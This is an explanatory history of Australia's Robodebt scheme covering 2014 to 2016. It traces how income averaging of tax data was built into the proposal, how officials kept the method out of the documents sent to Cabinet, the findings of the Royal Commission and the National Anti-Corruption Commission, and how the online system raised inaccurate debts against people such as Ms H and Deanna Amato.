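# Origins and Design of Australia's Robodebt Scheme, 2015 to 2016

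## How Centrelink checked reported earnings before 2015

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that compared yearly tax records with the fortnightly earnings welfare recipients had reported, and raised debts where the two did not match. It began with pilots in 2015 and lasted until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that reported in July 2023, concluded that the scheme's method of calculating income was inaccurate and unlawful. That method was in the plan from the first papers of 2014, well before the system went online.

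"Robodebt" is a nickname. Services Australia, as the department that ran the scheme is now called, lists four official titles for its successive versions, beginning with the PAYG Manual Intervention Process and the Online Compliance Intervention. All of them shortened an older procedure for checking reported earnings.

### Two departments and a tax office

The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran Centrelink, the income support service, which took claims, recorded what recipients earned, sent out payments and recovered overpayments. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy and legislation. DHS could decide for itself how many officers to put on a check or how to word a letter, but it needed DSS if it wanted to treat earnings differently, and Parliament if the change required a new law. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had no part in paying welfare,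 but it was involved because employers told it what they had paid their staff.

Each department had its own minister and its own secretary (the public servant at its head), but the Minister for Social Services had overall responsibility for both. On 22 October 2014 the two secretaries, Kathryn Campbell of DHS and Finn Pratt of DSS, signed an agreement to work together "seamlessly", including by sharing information and taking a common approach to advising the government. By then their officers had been discussing what became Robodebt for about a week. The departments never cooperated on it as closely as the agreement envisaged, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation into six people connected with the scheme. The officials who knew how much work it took to review someone's earnings were in DHS, while most of those who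 knew why the law required that work were in DSS.

### The fortnightly income test

People on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment payment at the time, could do some paid work and still receive support. Each fortnight, they told Centrelink how much they had earned. Earnings above a certain amount reduced that fortnight's payment, and high enough earnings reduced it to zero.

The legislation based each fortnight's payment on the income a recipient "first earned, derived or received" during that fortnight. The three verbs cover cases where the work and the pay fall on different dates. "First" presumably stops the same wages from counting twice, once when the person does the work and again when the money arrives.

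The National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes an email of 16 January 2015 in which Andrew Whitecross, who managed the DSS branch for payment rates and means testing, explained that income was assessed fortnightly so that support would be there when people needed it most. A casual worker who gets no shifts for a fortnight still has to pay rent, even if they earned well the month before. The Royal Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), gives the same rationale. *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), an expert study for the inquiry, also refers to a long-standing policy of encouraging recipients to work part-time, and a fortnightly test suits people whose hours vary.

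Anyone checking payments afterwards cannot tell from a yearly earnings total whether a person was overpaid. For example, two people could each earn $13,000 in a financial year (July to June in Australia) and draw Newstart from January to June, reporting no earnings in those months. If the first earned $1,000 a fortnight from July to December and then lost the job, that person reported honestly and owes nothing. If the second earned $500 every fortnight of the year, that person hid half a year's wages and owes a good deal.

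### From a tax record to a debt

Pay-As-You-Go (PAYG) data were yearly totals of this kind. For each employee, an employer reported to the ATO how much it had paid and over what dates. The employer did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year, so a six-week job might appear in the records as a twelve-month job.

Australia's welfare agencies began data matching in 1991 and started using PAYG data in 2004, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies. DHS obtained the data from the ATO and compared them with the total earnings each recipient had declared. DHS staff called it a match when the PAYG figure suggested that someone had earned more than they reported.

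At that stage, DHS treated a match only as a reason to investigate. It scored the matches using a risk matrix meant to identify the recipients most likely to have misreported, and passed the highest-risk cases to compliance officers. An officer checked the person's file for anything that explained the gap, such as wages earned in months when the person was not on a payment. If the file did not explain it, the officer asked the recipient for an explanation and for evidence such as payslips.

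Glenn notes that DHS had always asked recipients to collect information about their earnings during a review. If they could not provide it, officers could still seek it from employers. The Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 gave the department power to demand information from third parties, and officers used it to obtain more specific payment records. A former employee has no such power, which matters a good deal when the employer is uncooperative or the two parted on bad terms.

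With payslips or payroll records, the officer could calculate the debt as the law required. For each fortnight, the officer used the person's actual earnings to work out what Centrelink should have paid, then compared that with what it did pay. The debt was the total of the overpayments. A recipient who disagreed could ask for a review inside the department and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could reconsider the decision on its merits.

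The process was slow, which hurt recipients as well as DHS. In a January 2015 draft brief quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, DHS officials complained that reviews took a lot of staff time and often happened up to three years after the misreporting began, by which time the debt had grown large. The criticism is fair, since a person who repeated an honest mistake for two years would have been much better off with an early phone call.

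Glenn estimates that around 20 per cent of the people DHS contacted had no debt, even though DHS had selected the cases it thought riskiest. He cites 17 per cent for 2007–08 and 25.5 per cent for 2009–10. These yearly figures come from a progress report on Centrelink's data matching generally, so they may not describe PAYG reviews exactly, but they give a rough idea of how often a mismatch had an innocent explanation.

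### Averaging as a last resort

When the payslips were gone and the employer could not help, officials could fall back on income averaging, also called apportioning or smoothing, a method that went back more than thirty years. The officer divided the total earnings by the number of fortnights in the period and treated the person as if they had earned that amount in each one. For the imaginary pair above, averaging $13,000 over the whole year gives $500 a fortnight, which is right for the second person but wrong in every fortnight for the first.

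The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes two conditions for using averaging. The yearly figure had to suggest that the recipient had under-declared income, and a full investigation had to have failed to show how much of the income was earned while the recipient was on benefits. The practice came with a warning to take particular care, since averaging could leave some people worse off. DHS's compliance staff understood the rule the same way. In a June 2014 minute, the branch then working on the new proposal acknowledged that departmental policy allowed averaging of match data only as "a last resort", where neither the recipient nor a third party could supply the information.

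This older use of averaging was lawful in the right circumstances. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the Royal Commission's findings, states that averaging is not unlawful in itself and that the Social Security Act provides for it in some limited situations. Before Robodebt, officers used it fairly seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that gave some assurance the result was reliable. If a recipient confirmed having earned a regular wage throughout the period, for example, dividing the total by the number of fortnights was a sensible way to work out the real figures. Using an average requires some evidence that the person's pay was even, and in the old process an officer had at least looked for that evidence. Robodebt would apply averages automatically to people who had not explained a match, without asking the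 employer first.

It is harder to say how well the fallback worked. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that averaging sometimes overstated people's fortnightly income, but apparently not often, and that there were few complaints, if any. I would not rely on the lack of complaints as evidence that averaging worked well.

Someone who could not find payslips for the review was unlikely to find them for an appeal, and so had little evidence to support a complaint. Officers rarely averaged income, which is a better reason to think the damage was small than any lack of complaints.

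### Why most matches went unexamined

An officer had to do all this for every file, and there were far more files than officers could handle. Glenn reports that matching produced roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, of which DHS investigated roughly 20,000, or about one in fifteen. DHS left the rest alone because of the cost of investigating them by hand.

From 2010–11 onwards DHS could store its match data, which allowed managers to count the accumulating cases it had not reviewed. On 24 October 2014 Ben Lumley, the DHS director for data strategy and analytics, counted 866,857 matches from the three financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13 on which nobody had started a review. This is consistent with the Ombudsman's figure, since adding the roughly 60,000 cases reviewed over those years gives a total of about 309,000 matches a year. The count probably includes some people more than once,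 because anyone with a mismatch in more than one year could appear in it repeatedly.

Three weeks later, on 12 November, Jan Bailey, a DHS national manager responsible for payment integrity, emailed newer figures to a deputy secretary. For 2013–14 DHS had received matches for 260,000 customers (the department's word for recipients), and it had the resources for approximately 30,000 of the highest-risk reviews that year, or about one for every nine customers matched.

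Bailey's figure of 30,000 is higher than the 20,000 in the Ombudsman's report and the roughly 20,000 files a year in the Royal Commission's overview, in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. The figures probably measure different things. The lower one describes how many files DHS typically reviewed in past years, while Bailey was stating how many it could review in the year then under way. Capacity may have grown, or DHS may have expected to review more than usual. The difference hardly affects the size of the backlog, because on either figure DHS left around nine in ten matches unreviewed.

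The Royal Commission's overview sharply criticises the thinking inside government about how much the unopened matches were worth. Officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies meant a correspondingly large sum to collect. But a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment. DHS had also chosen its 20,000 or so files for review because they had the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment, so the reviews had probably already recovered most of the money for those years.

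The second point seems to have received too little weight at the time. If around a fifth of the people DHS contacted owed nothing, even though it was contacting the riskiest cases, then among the cases it had passed over the proportion was presumably higher and the actual debts smaller. Some of the 866,857 matches surely concealed real overpayments, but DHS could not tell which ones without payslips, and getting the payslips was the expensive part. In April 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the DHS compliance branch, had already asked colleagues the question that would shape the new scheme: why did the department need to seek further verification at all, when it had data from a trusted third party?

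## How the proposal became a 2015–16 budget measure

A paper dated 28 March 2014 had already outlined an answer to Ryman's question. It arose from discussions in the DHS compliance branch about simplifying reviews. Under the proposal, DHS would tell a recipient what the tax data showed, warn them that applying the data might create a debt, and give them a number to call. If the recipient did nothing, DHS would apply the data. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, this appears to be the first version of the proposal that DHS later called the PAYG Clean Up.

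Ryman saw the difficulty at once, noting in his email of 1 April that using tax data for earnings would mean making assumptions about "smoothing income over an extended period". In his June minute, he treated the obstacle as a matter of departmental policy that officials might change by appealing to the government's deregulation agenda.

In July a DHS lawyer, John Barnett, raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. Ryman told a colleague that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". Tenille Collins, who worked on the proposal, later testified that the lawyers and the branch had agreed that inaccurate debts would be dealt with through internal reviews and appeals, which help only people who seek them.

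DHS took the idea to DSS on 14 October 2014, at a meeting about possible measures for the next budget. Scott Britton, who headed the compliance branch, recorded that they had discussed "the large number of matches we create with no capacity to complete". Two DSS officers who attended meetings with DHS that month later described their first reactions to the proposal. One found it laughable and the other thought it so bad that he wanted to swear, but neither told DHS.

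So DHS carried on. In November Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for business integrity, guessed that the proposal would save nearly $1 billion over four years. Later that month a project officer tried averaging on matches from 2010–11 and found an apparent overpayment in 94 per cent of cases, a higher share than officers had found by checking the riskiest files by hand. The two samples may differ, but the result should have caused concern. A paper on the proposal's assumptions, circulated in December, even recorded that smoothing increased debts by 13.06 per cent.

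By 12 December the branch had a draft New Policy Proposal (NPP), the document that sets out a measure and its costs for ministers deciding the budget. It proposed 866,857 "interventions", one for every match in the backlog, with the savings left blank. In the checklist at the back, someone had answered "yes" to whether the legal risk had been assessed and "no" to whether the proposal needed legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted a DHS lawyer about either answer.

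### The advice DSS kept to itself

DSS had already reached the opposite view. On 7 November David Mason, an acting director in its means testing branch, advised colleagues that averaging earnings over a long period was inconsistent with the legislation, which assessed earnings fortnightly. A debt calculated that way could be legally wrong, and he could not see how an official could validly decide its amount or how the department could defend it before a tribunal or court. DHS also had the power to ask employers for the actual figures, which made averaging even harder to justify.

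Mason also advised that DSS could not let a smoothed debt reach a tribunal, so DHS would have to investigate fully whenever a recipient asked for a review. In practice, only those who asked would get a proper calculation, and everyone else's debt would be based on averaged income. Mason warned that the proposal might also discourage people from appealing and mislead them about what they had to prove.

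Murray Kimber, a DSS branch manager, told colleagues on 12 November that they would "now take this off the table" and would inform DHS once they had final legal advice. The same day, Jan Bailey of DHS told her deputy secretary that DSS had not yet said whether it supported the change.

The request for legal advice did not reach Simon Jordan, a DSS lawyer, until 3 December. He answered on 18 December, in a single sentence, that a debt derived from smoothing "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". His advice was more guarded than Mason's but supported the same conclusion. The Christmas shutdown seems to have begun by then, and nobody passed either advice to DHS. If DSS had forwarded Mason's email in November, DHS would have had the objection in writing before any minister asked for savings.

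### A new minister and $1.2 billion

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014, and said in an interview the next month that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". On 30 December Kathryn Campbell, the DHS secretary, interrupted her leave to brief him. He asked for a paper on how the department protected welfare spending, with options for strengthening those protections, especially against fraud. There is no sign that he asked for averaging, or for anything to do with old tax records. But DHS already had the PAYG Clean Up, and Withnell included it in the paper's first draft of 9 January.

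That draft put gross savings at $1.2 billion, enough to "more than off-set the cost of all other proposals". It explicitly stated that DHS would use "an income smoothing methodology" and that this required a change of departmental policy. By 15 January, after Withnell and Kimber spoke by telephone, the draft also stated that the proposal might need legislation.

The $1.2 billion averaged about $1,380 for each of the 866,857 interventions, including those that would find no debt. For a rough comparison, according to figures from Kimber's branch, 803,266 targeted compliance reviews across the payments DSS managed in 2013–14 produced 103,779 debts worth about $356 million, or roughly $440 a review. Reviews based on tax data may well have yielded more than the average, but DHS was still expecting about three times the usual return from files it had passed over in favour of riskier ones.

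On 16 January Andrew Whitecross of DSS advised Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary for social security, against the proposal. Four days later, more than ten weeks after Mason's advice, DSS put its objections to DHS in writing. It said that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income" and that neither current policy nor legislation supported it. Catherine Halbert, who sent the comments, added that DSS felt "particularly strongly" about this measure.

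Ryman drafted a rebuttal the next day. He argued that DHS would give recipients the chance to supply fortnightly figures and that it already averaged income as a last resort. He asked two colleagues whether there was "any exposure", and Collins thought there was none. On 22 January another colleague, Michelle Poel, drafted a question asking the department's own lawyers whether they knew of any impediment to applying smoothed income to a person's record. Ryman told her to hold off, because "we are very safe based on the policy advice we have to date". The DHS lawyers had advised on the proposal eight days earlier, but nobody had asked them whether averaging was lawful, and their advice did not address it.

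### The afternoon of 22 January

At one o'clock that day Whitecross and Halbert spoke by teleconference with Withnell and his DHS colleague Catherine Rule. Whitecross later testified that he raised three objections. First, an average could not by itself establish an overpayment in a given fortnight. Second, it could help find possible discrepancies, but only for people who had been on a payment for the whole period the tax record covered. Third, small discrepancies probably did not reflect misreporting and would cost too much to investigate, so DHS could not realistically count them as savings.

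By this account, Withnell was frustrated but did not dispute the criticisms. He said that DHS lacked the staff to collect the information Whitecross wanted, and that it would never reach $1.2 billion if it left out small discrepancies and people who had been on a payment for only part of the period. This means the estimate depended on the cases in which averaging was least reliable. Afterwards, Whitecross expected to hear no more of the proposal.

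At 4:27 pm Withnell sent a new version of the attachment describing the proposal to Malisa Golightly, the DHS deputy secretary supervising the brief. He wrote that he had made changes to "tighten up and make clearer". The new version no longer mentioned smoothing, averaging or the need for legislation, although it still said that policy might have to change. Campbell had received a draft with the smoothing passage shortly before 4 pm. She received the new version at 5:37 pm, called it "much more 'punchy'" and pointed out a typing error.

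DSS saw the redraft the next morning and tried to put the warning back. Whitecross had realised overnight that Parliament would have to change the law retrospectively for the scheme to reach debts from 2010 to 2013, which he thought "pretty fatal". Kimber drafted a strong paragraph on the point. Golightly then asked Halbert why DSS could not just say that the proposal needed legislation, and Whitecross cut the wording down. His version said that the approach would involve legislative change and that there might be questions about making it retrospective. It also described the savings figure as an upper bound that was unlikely to reflect what the government would realistically collect.

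Withnell suggested changing "would" to "may", or attributing the view to DSS. Golightly chose the second, and by 28 January the draft stated that DSS had advised that legislative change would be needed. The minister therefore received the warning, but as another department's opinion, and the attachment no longer described the method DSS had warned about.

Golightly discussed the draft with Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, by telephone on 2 February. The only surviving record is Payne's notebook, where she wrote "cracking down" and then a question about what they could do without legislating.

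### From Executive Minute to Cabinet

The finished brief, an Executive Minute dated 12 February, asked Morrison for authority to develop the proposal, now called "Increased use of Employment Income matching". Its second page said that DHS could do the work under existing arrangements, though changes to policy and law would strengthen it significantly. Page 10 reported the DSS advice that the initiative needed legislation. The Minute did not describe the averaging method, but it mentioned "legislative and policy constraints" that required DHS to apply income fortnightly. A minister reading it closely would have learned that DSS thought the law had to change, but to understand why, he would have had to infer that DHS planned to average income.

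Morrison signed on 20 February. He agreed to the development of a package of measures and to DHS working with DSS on policy and legislative changes.

Within a week, the plan no longer included those changes. Wilson testified that Golightly told her around 25 February that Morrison wanted to avoid legislation, and that she replied that DSS's "bottom line" was that DHS could not change how it calculated income without an amendment. Her account warrants some caution because the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission accepted Morrison's denial that he had ever expressed a wish to avoid legislation. Golightly may have taken the idea from Payne or, as the commission thought more likely, from a general belief among senior officials that the Senate might block a bill.

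On the morning of 27 February, Withnell and Britton met Kimber and his superior, Paul McBride, at DSS. Withnell described a "revised proposal" that would not change how income was calculated. He later admitted telling the two DSS officers that there would be no averaging, and McBride confirmed that he had said so. Britton did not remember hearing this and said it would have surprised him, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the proposal.

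Back at DHS, Withnell had Ryman edit the draft NPP. Ryman replaced a sentence explaining that DHS would distribute the income reported by the ATO equally over the period of employment with an assurance that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed" or how DHS calculated overpayments. According to the checklist, no legislation was required. The cost estimates were still based on DHS averaging the income of anyone who failed to respond.

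DSS staff noticed the checklist. On 4 March one of their lawyers, David Hertzberg, advised that the package as a whole would clearly need some amendments, and the next day Kimber told Britton that the NPP had to say so. Britton acknowledged the email, but DHS did not add the warning. On 6 March Britton heard that the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal office, had assessed the NPP and that no legislation was needed to authorise the spending. Whether DHS could lawfully calculate debts by averaging was a separate issue, and Ryman said he had understood the difference. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every NPP state whether the law must change for the proposal to be lawfully implemented, as distinct from whether it must change to authorise spending.

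By 24 March a DSS checklist of possible amendments no longer listed any for income matching, which Ryman took as agreement. Why DSS gave way is still unclear, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission gives two accounts that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, it says Kimber and McBride knew by 25 March that the scheme involved averaging and had accepted the DHS view that this was just the old practice of averaging as a last resort. In another, it says they probably still did not know about the averaging in August 2015. If the second account is right, Withnell's assurance had convinced DSS. The first is arguably worse, because it would mean DSS dropped a legal objection without any new legal advice on averaging.

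The Expenditure Review Committee (ERC), the Cabinet committee that approves budget measures, met on 25 March and approved the measure, which was in one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio. Members worked mainly from a summary by the Department of Finance, which opposed the measure, while the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet supported it. The attached NPP stated that DHS would not change how it assessed income. It did not mention averaging and contained no warning about legislation.

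The government announced the measure in the May 2015 budget as part of a package, Strengthening the Integrity of Welfare Payments, which it expected to save $1.7 billion. Judging by DHS's own figure, most of that was to come from income matching. In a paper prepared for the next minister in February 2016, DHS still put the gross savings from income matching at $1.2 billion, covering all 866,857 matches. A gross figure is not an exact share of the total, but DHS had evidently not lowered it in response to Whitecross's criticisms.

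### What two inquiries found

The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Withnell had acted deliberately to mislead the ERC. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Kimber and McBride, and through them DSS. It was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the ERC, because Ryman and Britton might by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no legislation.

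The Expenditure Review Committee received the New Policy Proposal from which Withnell had removed references to income averaging. A sincere belief that averaging was lawful would not explain why he hid it. The evidence concerning the Department of Social Services is stronger, because he admitted telling the department outright that averaging would play no part.

Withnell changed his explanation. He told the Royal Commission that DHS had abandoned averaging before the proposal went to Cabinet. In 2025 he said that DHS would have averaged only after a full manual investigation, as it always had. His lawyers then argued that there was too little evidence of what he had said on 27 February, and that in any case he was following Golightly's instructions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected all of this. DHS was promising about 867,000 interventions in three years, far more than its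 officers could investigate by hand. When pressed, Withnell agreed that, on his account, DHS had sent Cabinet a plan without a settled process or a matching costing. The investigators accepted that he was exhausted and that Golightly put relentless pressure on her staff, but did not think this excused him. They did not refer him to prosecutors, because key admissions he had made to them were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

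The Royal Commission found that Campbell was knowingly involved in misleading the ERC, but the later investigation found no corrupt conduct on her part.

The Royal Commission found that Morrison knew from the Executive Minute that DSS thought legislation was necessary, and that he should have asked why the NPP said otherwise. It concluded that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry". The Commission also rejected his evidence that officials had told him averaging was "an established practice and a foundational way in which DHS worked". That passage was read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The New Daily (2023) reported that Morrison rejected every adverse finding as wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by documents.

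The Royal Commission considered, among other things, whether Morrison had met his responsibility as a minister to keep Cabinet properly informed. A minister can fail to do that through carelessness. The Commission left open whether he had also been dishonest and referred that possibility for investigation. The second inquiry considered whether he had engaged in corrupt conduct, which required dishonesty, partiality or a breach of public trust. A finding that Morrison was not corrupt is therefore compatible with a finding that he failed to keep Cabinet properly informed.

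The National Anti-Corruption Commission went further than it needed to and did not accept that Morrison should have realised the NPP was misleading. It reasoned that departments often disagreed early on and settled their differences later, and that ministers took a finished NPP as the departments' assurance that they had done so. It thought that if Morrison had asked, DSS would probably have said that it now understood the scheme better. The Royal Commission thought the answer would have been that DHS had given up averaging. Either answer might have satisfied a busy minister, but the second should have puzzled Morrison if, as the Royal Commission found, he knew that the scheme relied on averaging.

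Morrison (2026) welcomed the outcome in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* and said it showed his evidence about the long-standing practice "was not untrue". The investigators found that averaging as a last resort was an old practice, but they expressly declined to decide whether anyone had told Morrison this before Cabinet approved the scheme.

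## How the system turned yearly tax data into a debt

The Online Compliance Intervention (OCI), which DHS put online in July 2016, averaged people's income, regardless of what ministers had read in the New Policy Proposal. For example, Glenn investigated a complaint involving a woman he calls Ms H, who left a job in November 2010, moved for personal reasons and claimed Newstart, telling Centrelink that she had left the job. Nearly six years later, DHS billed her for $5,874.53, although she owed nothing.

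### The match and the letter

Ms H's case began with an exchange of files. For each financial year, DHS sent the ATO the names, birth dates and past addresses of everyone who had received income support, and the ATO sent back the earnings it held for them. DHS told Glenn that it sent about 80 million identities and got back about six million matches. Australia had roughly 24 million people, so DHS presumably sent many people's details several times, under each name and address on file.

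DHS then applied "fuzzy logic", a list of rules for ignoring trivial differences, such as an employer's name with "Pty Ltd" missing. It used further rules to identify likely overpayments from the size of the gap and how long the person had been on payments. The later stages also ran on fixed rules that people had written, and no part of the system used machine learning.

On 30 September 2016 Centrelink wrote to Ms H about a discrepancy between the earnings she had reported and the tax records of two employers. It sent such letters to a person's account on the government's online portal, myGov, or to their last known address, which could be years out of date for former recipients. People had 21 days to go online and "confirm" their employment income, and the system sent a reminder after 14 days without a response. They could get two extensions online and more by contacting DHS, but Glenn found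 the procedure unclear, and the letter gave no telephone number until 20 January 2017.

DHS warned in the letter that it would otherwise update the person's record with the tax data, but did not explain that this meant averaging. Glenn also objects to the word "confirm", because someone who recognised the yearly total might think agreeing to it was enough. Mr S, a casual security guard, accepted the total in October 2016 because it was correct. He told Glenn he had claimed Newstart only when he had no work, but the system spread his wages over the whole period of employment and produced a debt of $3,777.43. DHS later reduced the debt to zero.

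Ms H did not respond to her letter. Once the deadline in the reminder had passed, the system averaged her income, calculated the debt and issued the notice without requiring an officer to examine her case first.

### Correcting the figures

People who did go online worked through several screens of tax data. They could correct the employer's details and the dates, and enter what they had earned in each pay period. They then had to declare that the information was true, and the declaration carried a warning about criminal penalties.

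If the new figures fell within preset limits, the system accepted them without requiring documents. Otherwise it flagged an error, and a compliance officer either fixed the problem and returned the case to the system or assessed the evidence by hand. DHS could ask for payslips at this point. Its policy was to accept bank statements when payslips were unavailable, but several people told Glenn that staff had refused them.

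The system averaged any income in the tax data that remained unexplained. If someone entered their pay for part of the period, it spread the remaining income evenly over the rest. It did not change any fortnight for which DHS had already verified the person's income. If an officer asked for proof of figures that looked unreasonable and the person did not provide it, DHS used the tax data instead.

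DHS could also add a 10 per cent recovery fee. The law exempted people who had a reasonable excuse for not providing information, but the system automatically charged the fee to anyone who did not respond. It also charged anyone who answered "no" when asked whether personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income correctly. DHS asked this before telling people they had a debt, so someone who believed they had reported everything properly would naturally answer "no".

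Compliance officers still handled flagged errors, helped callers through the screens and reassessed disputed debts. Other Centrelink staff had instructions to direct people to the website first.

### The averaging formula

The calculation itself was simple:

**assumed fortnightly income = total pay ÷ number of fortnights in the employment period**

For each fortnight on benefit, the system replaced the income the person had reported with this figure and worked out what Centrelink would then have paid. The debt was the total difference between those amounts and the actual payments.

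DHS planned to average income over the employment period that the employer had reported to the ATO, and Glenn confirms that the system did so. Many accounts, including the National Anti-Corruption Commission's summary, instead describe the method as division by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. The two methods give the same result when the employer's record covers the whole year, as Ms H's did for 2010–11.

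Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly pay is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. Assume that the first $104 of fortnightly income does not affect her payment, that she loses 50 cents for each dollar between $104 and $254, and that she loses 60 cents for each dollar above that. At an assumed income of $1,000, she would lose $75 for the income between $104 and $254 and $447.60 for the income above $254, or $522.60 a fortnight.

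| | Income in each fortnight at work | Income in each fortnight on benefit | Debt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Average over the whole year | $1,000 | $1,000 | $6,793.80 |
| Average over the true employment dates | $2,000 | $0 | $0 |

Averaging over the year moves half her wages into the months when she had none. With the recovery fee, she would owe almost $7,500.

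The rates here are illustrative because the real ones changed over the years DHS was reviewing. The example leaves out working credits, a concession in the income test. It also assumes that Centrelink had paid the woman at least $522.60 a fortnight, because she could not owe more than she had received.

Accurate dates are enough to prevent her debt because she earned the same amount every fortnight until the job ended. They may not help the student in Glenn's example, who works for two weeks in each holiday, because an employer may report that work as a single period from the first day to the last. They also would not help the many people who work continuously for uneven pay. In 2014, around 53 per cent of Australian casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to another, according to official statistics cited in an Austaxpolicy article.

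### What the 2014 tests measured

DHS's 2014 tests of averaging had produced an apparent overpayment in 94 per cent of the 2010–11 cases and a 13.06 per cent increase in debts, but neither figure shows how many people really owed money.

The 94 per cent is a count of the method's own results, right or wrong, and would have included Ms H. To find out how many were right, DHS would have had to obtain payslips for the same people and recalculate their debts. A high figure was to be expected because DHS had a match only where the tax total exceeded what the person had declared, so spreading that total evenly was almost certain to put some undeclared income into a fortnight on benefit.

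The 13.06 per cent figure is more informative because it compares averaging with another calculation, presumably one that used actual earnings. It suggests that averaging overcharged people overall, but does not show who was overcharged. For example, the total would rise by 13.06 per cent if averaging correctly billed nine people who owed $1,000 each and billed $1,175 to a tenth who owed nothing. Small overcharges for all nine debtors could produce the same percentage, as could large overcharges partly offset by undercharges. If DHS made the comparison only for people with established debts, it left out everyone like Ms H.

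In February 2017 DHS told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts averaging was likely to overstate or understate, although it had recorded more than two years earlier that averaging made debts larger. Its statement may be literally true, because the 2014 figure was for the total amount of debt rather than the number of people affected.

### Who had to find the evidence

In the new process DHS stopped asking employers for pay records, so if a recipient didn't respond, it went straight to averaging. Glenn lists this change first among the main efficiencies. DHS was therefore saving money by dropping the step that had established whether there was a debt.

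Joel Townsend, an administrative law specialist at Monash University, told the legal magazine LSJ that the system effectively shifted the onus of proof from Centrelink to the recipient. Few recipients had reason to be ready for this. DHS was asking about wages going back to July 2010, but when the system went online, its website advised people to keep employment records for only six months, and the ATO required people with simple tax affairs to keep theirs for two years.

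Ms H tried to get payslips, but the business had changed hands several times. On 3 November 2016 she uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. A compliance officer wrongly concluded that she had worked there all year, and on 2 December a debt collector demanded the full amount. When she asked whether Centrelink could contact the employer, an officer told her that this was her responsibility. Centrelink had already contacted the employer six years earlier, and a document on her file showed that the business had confirmed on 6 December 2010 that she left on 26 November. DHS reduced the debt to zero in January 2017.

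### How DHS defended the process

DHS said that people could correct the data. It told Glenn that if Mr S had entered a breakdown of his earnings, the system would have used it. Glenn agreed that the system could calculate a debt accurately if the recipient found the right figures and entered them properly.

That condition was hard to meet. Another complainant, Ms D, had payslips, a diary of her hours and her tax return, but could not work out where to enter her fortnightly earnings. She said the system had asked her only to confirm her employers and yearly totals. The system calculated a debt of $2,203.24. She requested a reassessment online and received a text message at two the next morning upholding the decision. A DHS specialist later recalculated the debt from her payslips, reducing it to $332.21.

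The department also argued that averaging was nothing new, although its own guideline kept the method as a last resort. The guideline warned that averaging over 12 months would give the wrong result for someone who, like the woman in the example above, had worked for part of the year and should have received a full payment at other times. The department then built a system that would bill people in her position.

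Finally, DHS could point to the right of review. People could ask for any number of reassessments as they found new information, and the routes of appeal had not changed. Reviews corrected serious errors. Glenn lists five debts that together fell from about $16,200 to about $1,200. The people who owed them had persisted enough to complain to the Ombudsman, and their cases may be much worse than average. One of them, Ms G, received her notice a few days before giving birth and then had a sick baby in hospital. She emailed DHS for an explanation, an officer tried once to reach her, and the system referred her to debt collectors on 2 December.

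About 20 per cent of the people contacted turned out to have no debt, and Glenn was reassured that this was similar to the rate under the manual process. He rightly objected to critics calling it an error rate, because these people had explained the discrepancy and DHS had not pursued them. But because the figure covers only people who gave an explanation, it cannot show how many of those who failed to respond received false debts.

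### The statute and the Amato case

DHS needed a legal basis for treating an average as a person's income in a particular fortnight. The Social Security Act 1991 allowed some exceptions to the fortnightly rule. The most useful one for DHS was section 1068-G8, part of the income test for Newstart. It allowed Centrelink to spread a payment evenly if it was one of a series, such as a monthly salary, in which each payment covered more than a fortnight and the timing and size were reasonably predictable.

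A PAYG total does not meet those conditions. It is the sum of a person's pay, and does not show whether they were paid monthly or weekly, or whether the amounts were predictable. Even for a monthly salary, the section spreads each payment over its own month, so it does not carry wages from a job that ended in November into the following May.

Other exceptions did not help DHS either. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019) cites section 1073, which spreads certain lump sums over 52 weeks but expressly excludes income from work. The lawyers argued that Parliament had specified when Centrelink could average income, and that DHS could not give itself a general permission to do so.

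They made this argument for Deanna Amato, who had worked at a café while studying and received Austudy, a payment for students aged 25 or older, in 2012. DHS raised a debt against her in 2018 under a successor to the OCI that used the same formula. The calculation appears in the Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019). Her employer had reported $24,811 for the whole financial year. DHS divided this by 366 days and multiplied by 14 to get $949.05 a fortnight. (Dividing by 26 would have given $954.27, so the common shorthand is close enough in a case like hers.)

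The result was a debt of $2,924.28, plus a penalty of $291.10. The debt was larger than the $2,882.20 Amato had received in Austudy for the period, because DHS had charged her for a fortnight in which it had paid her nothing.

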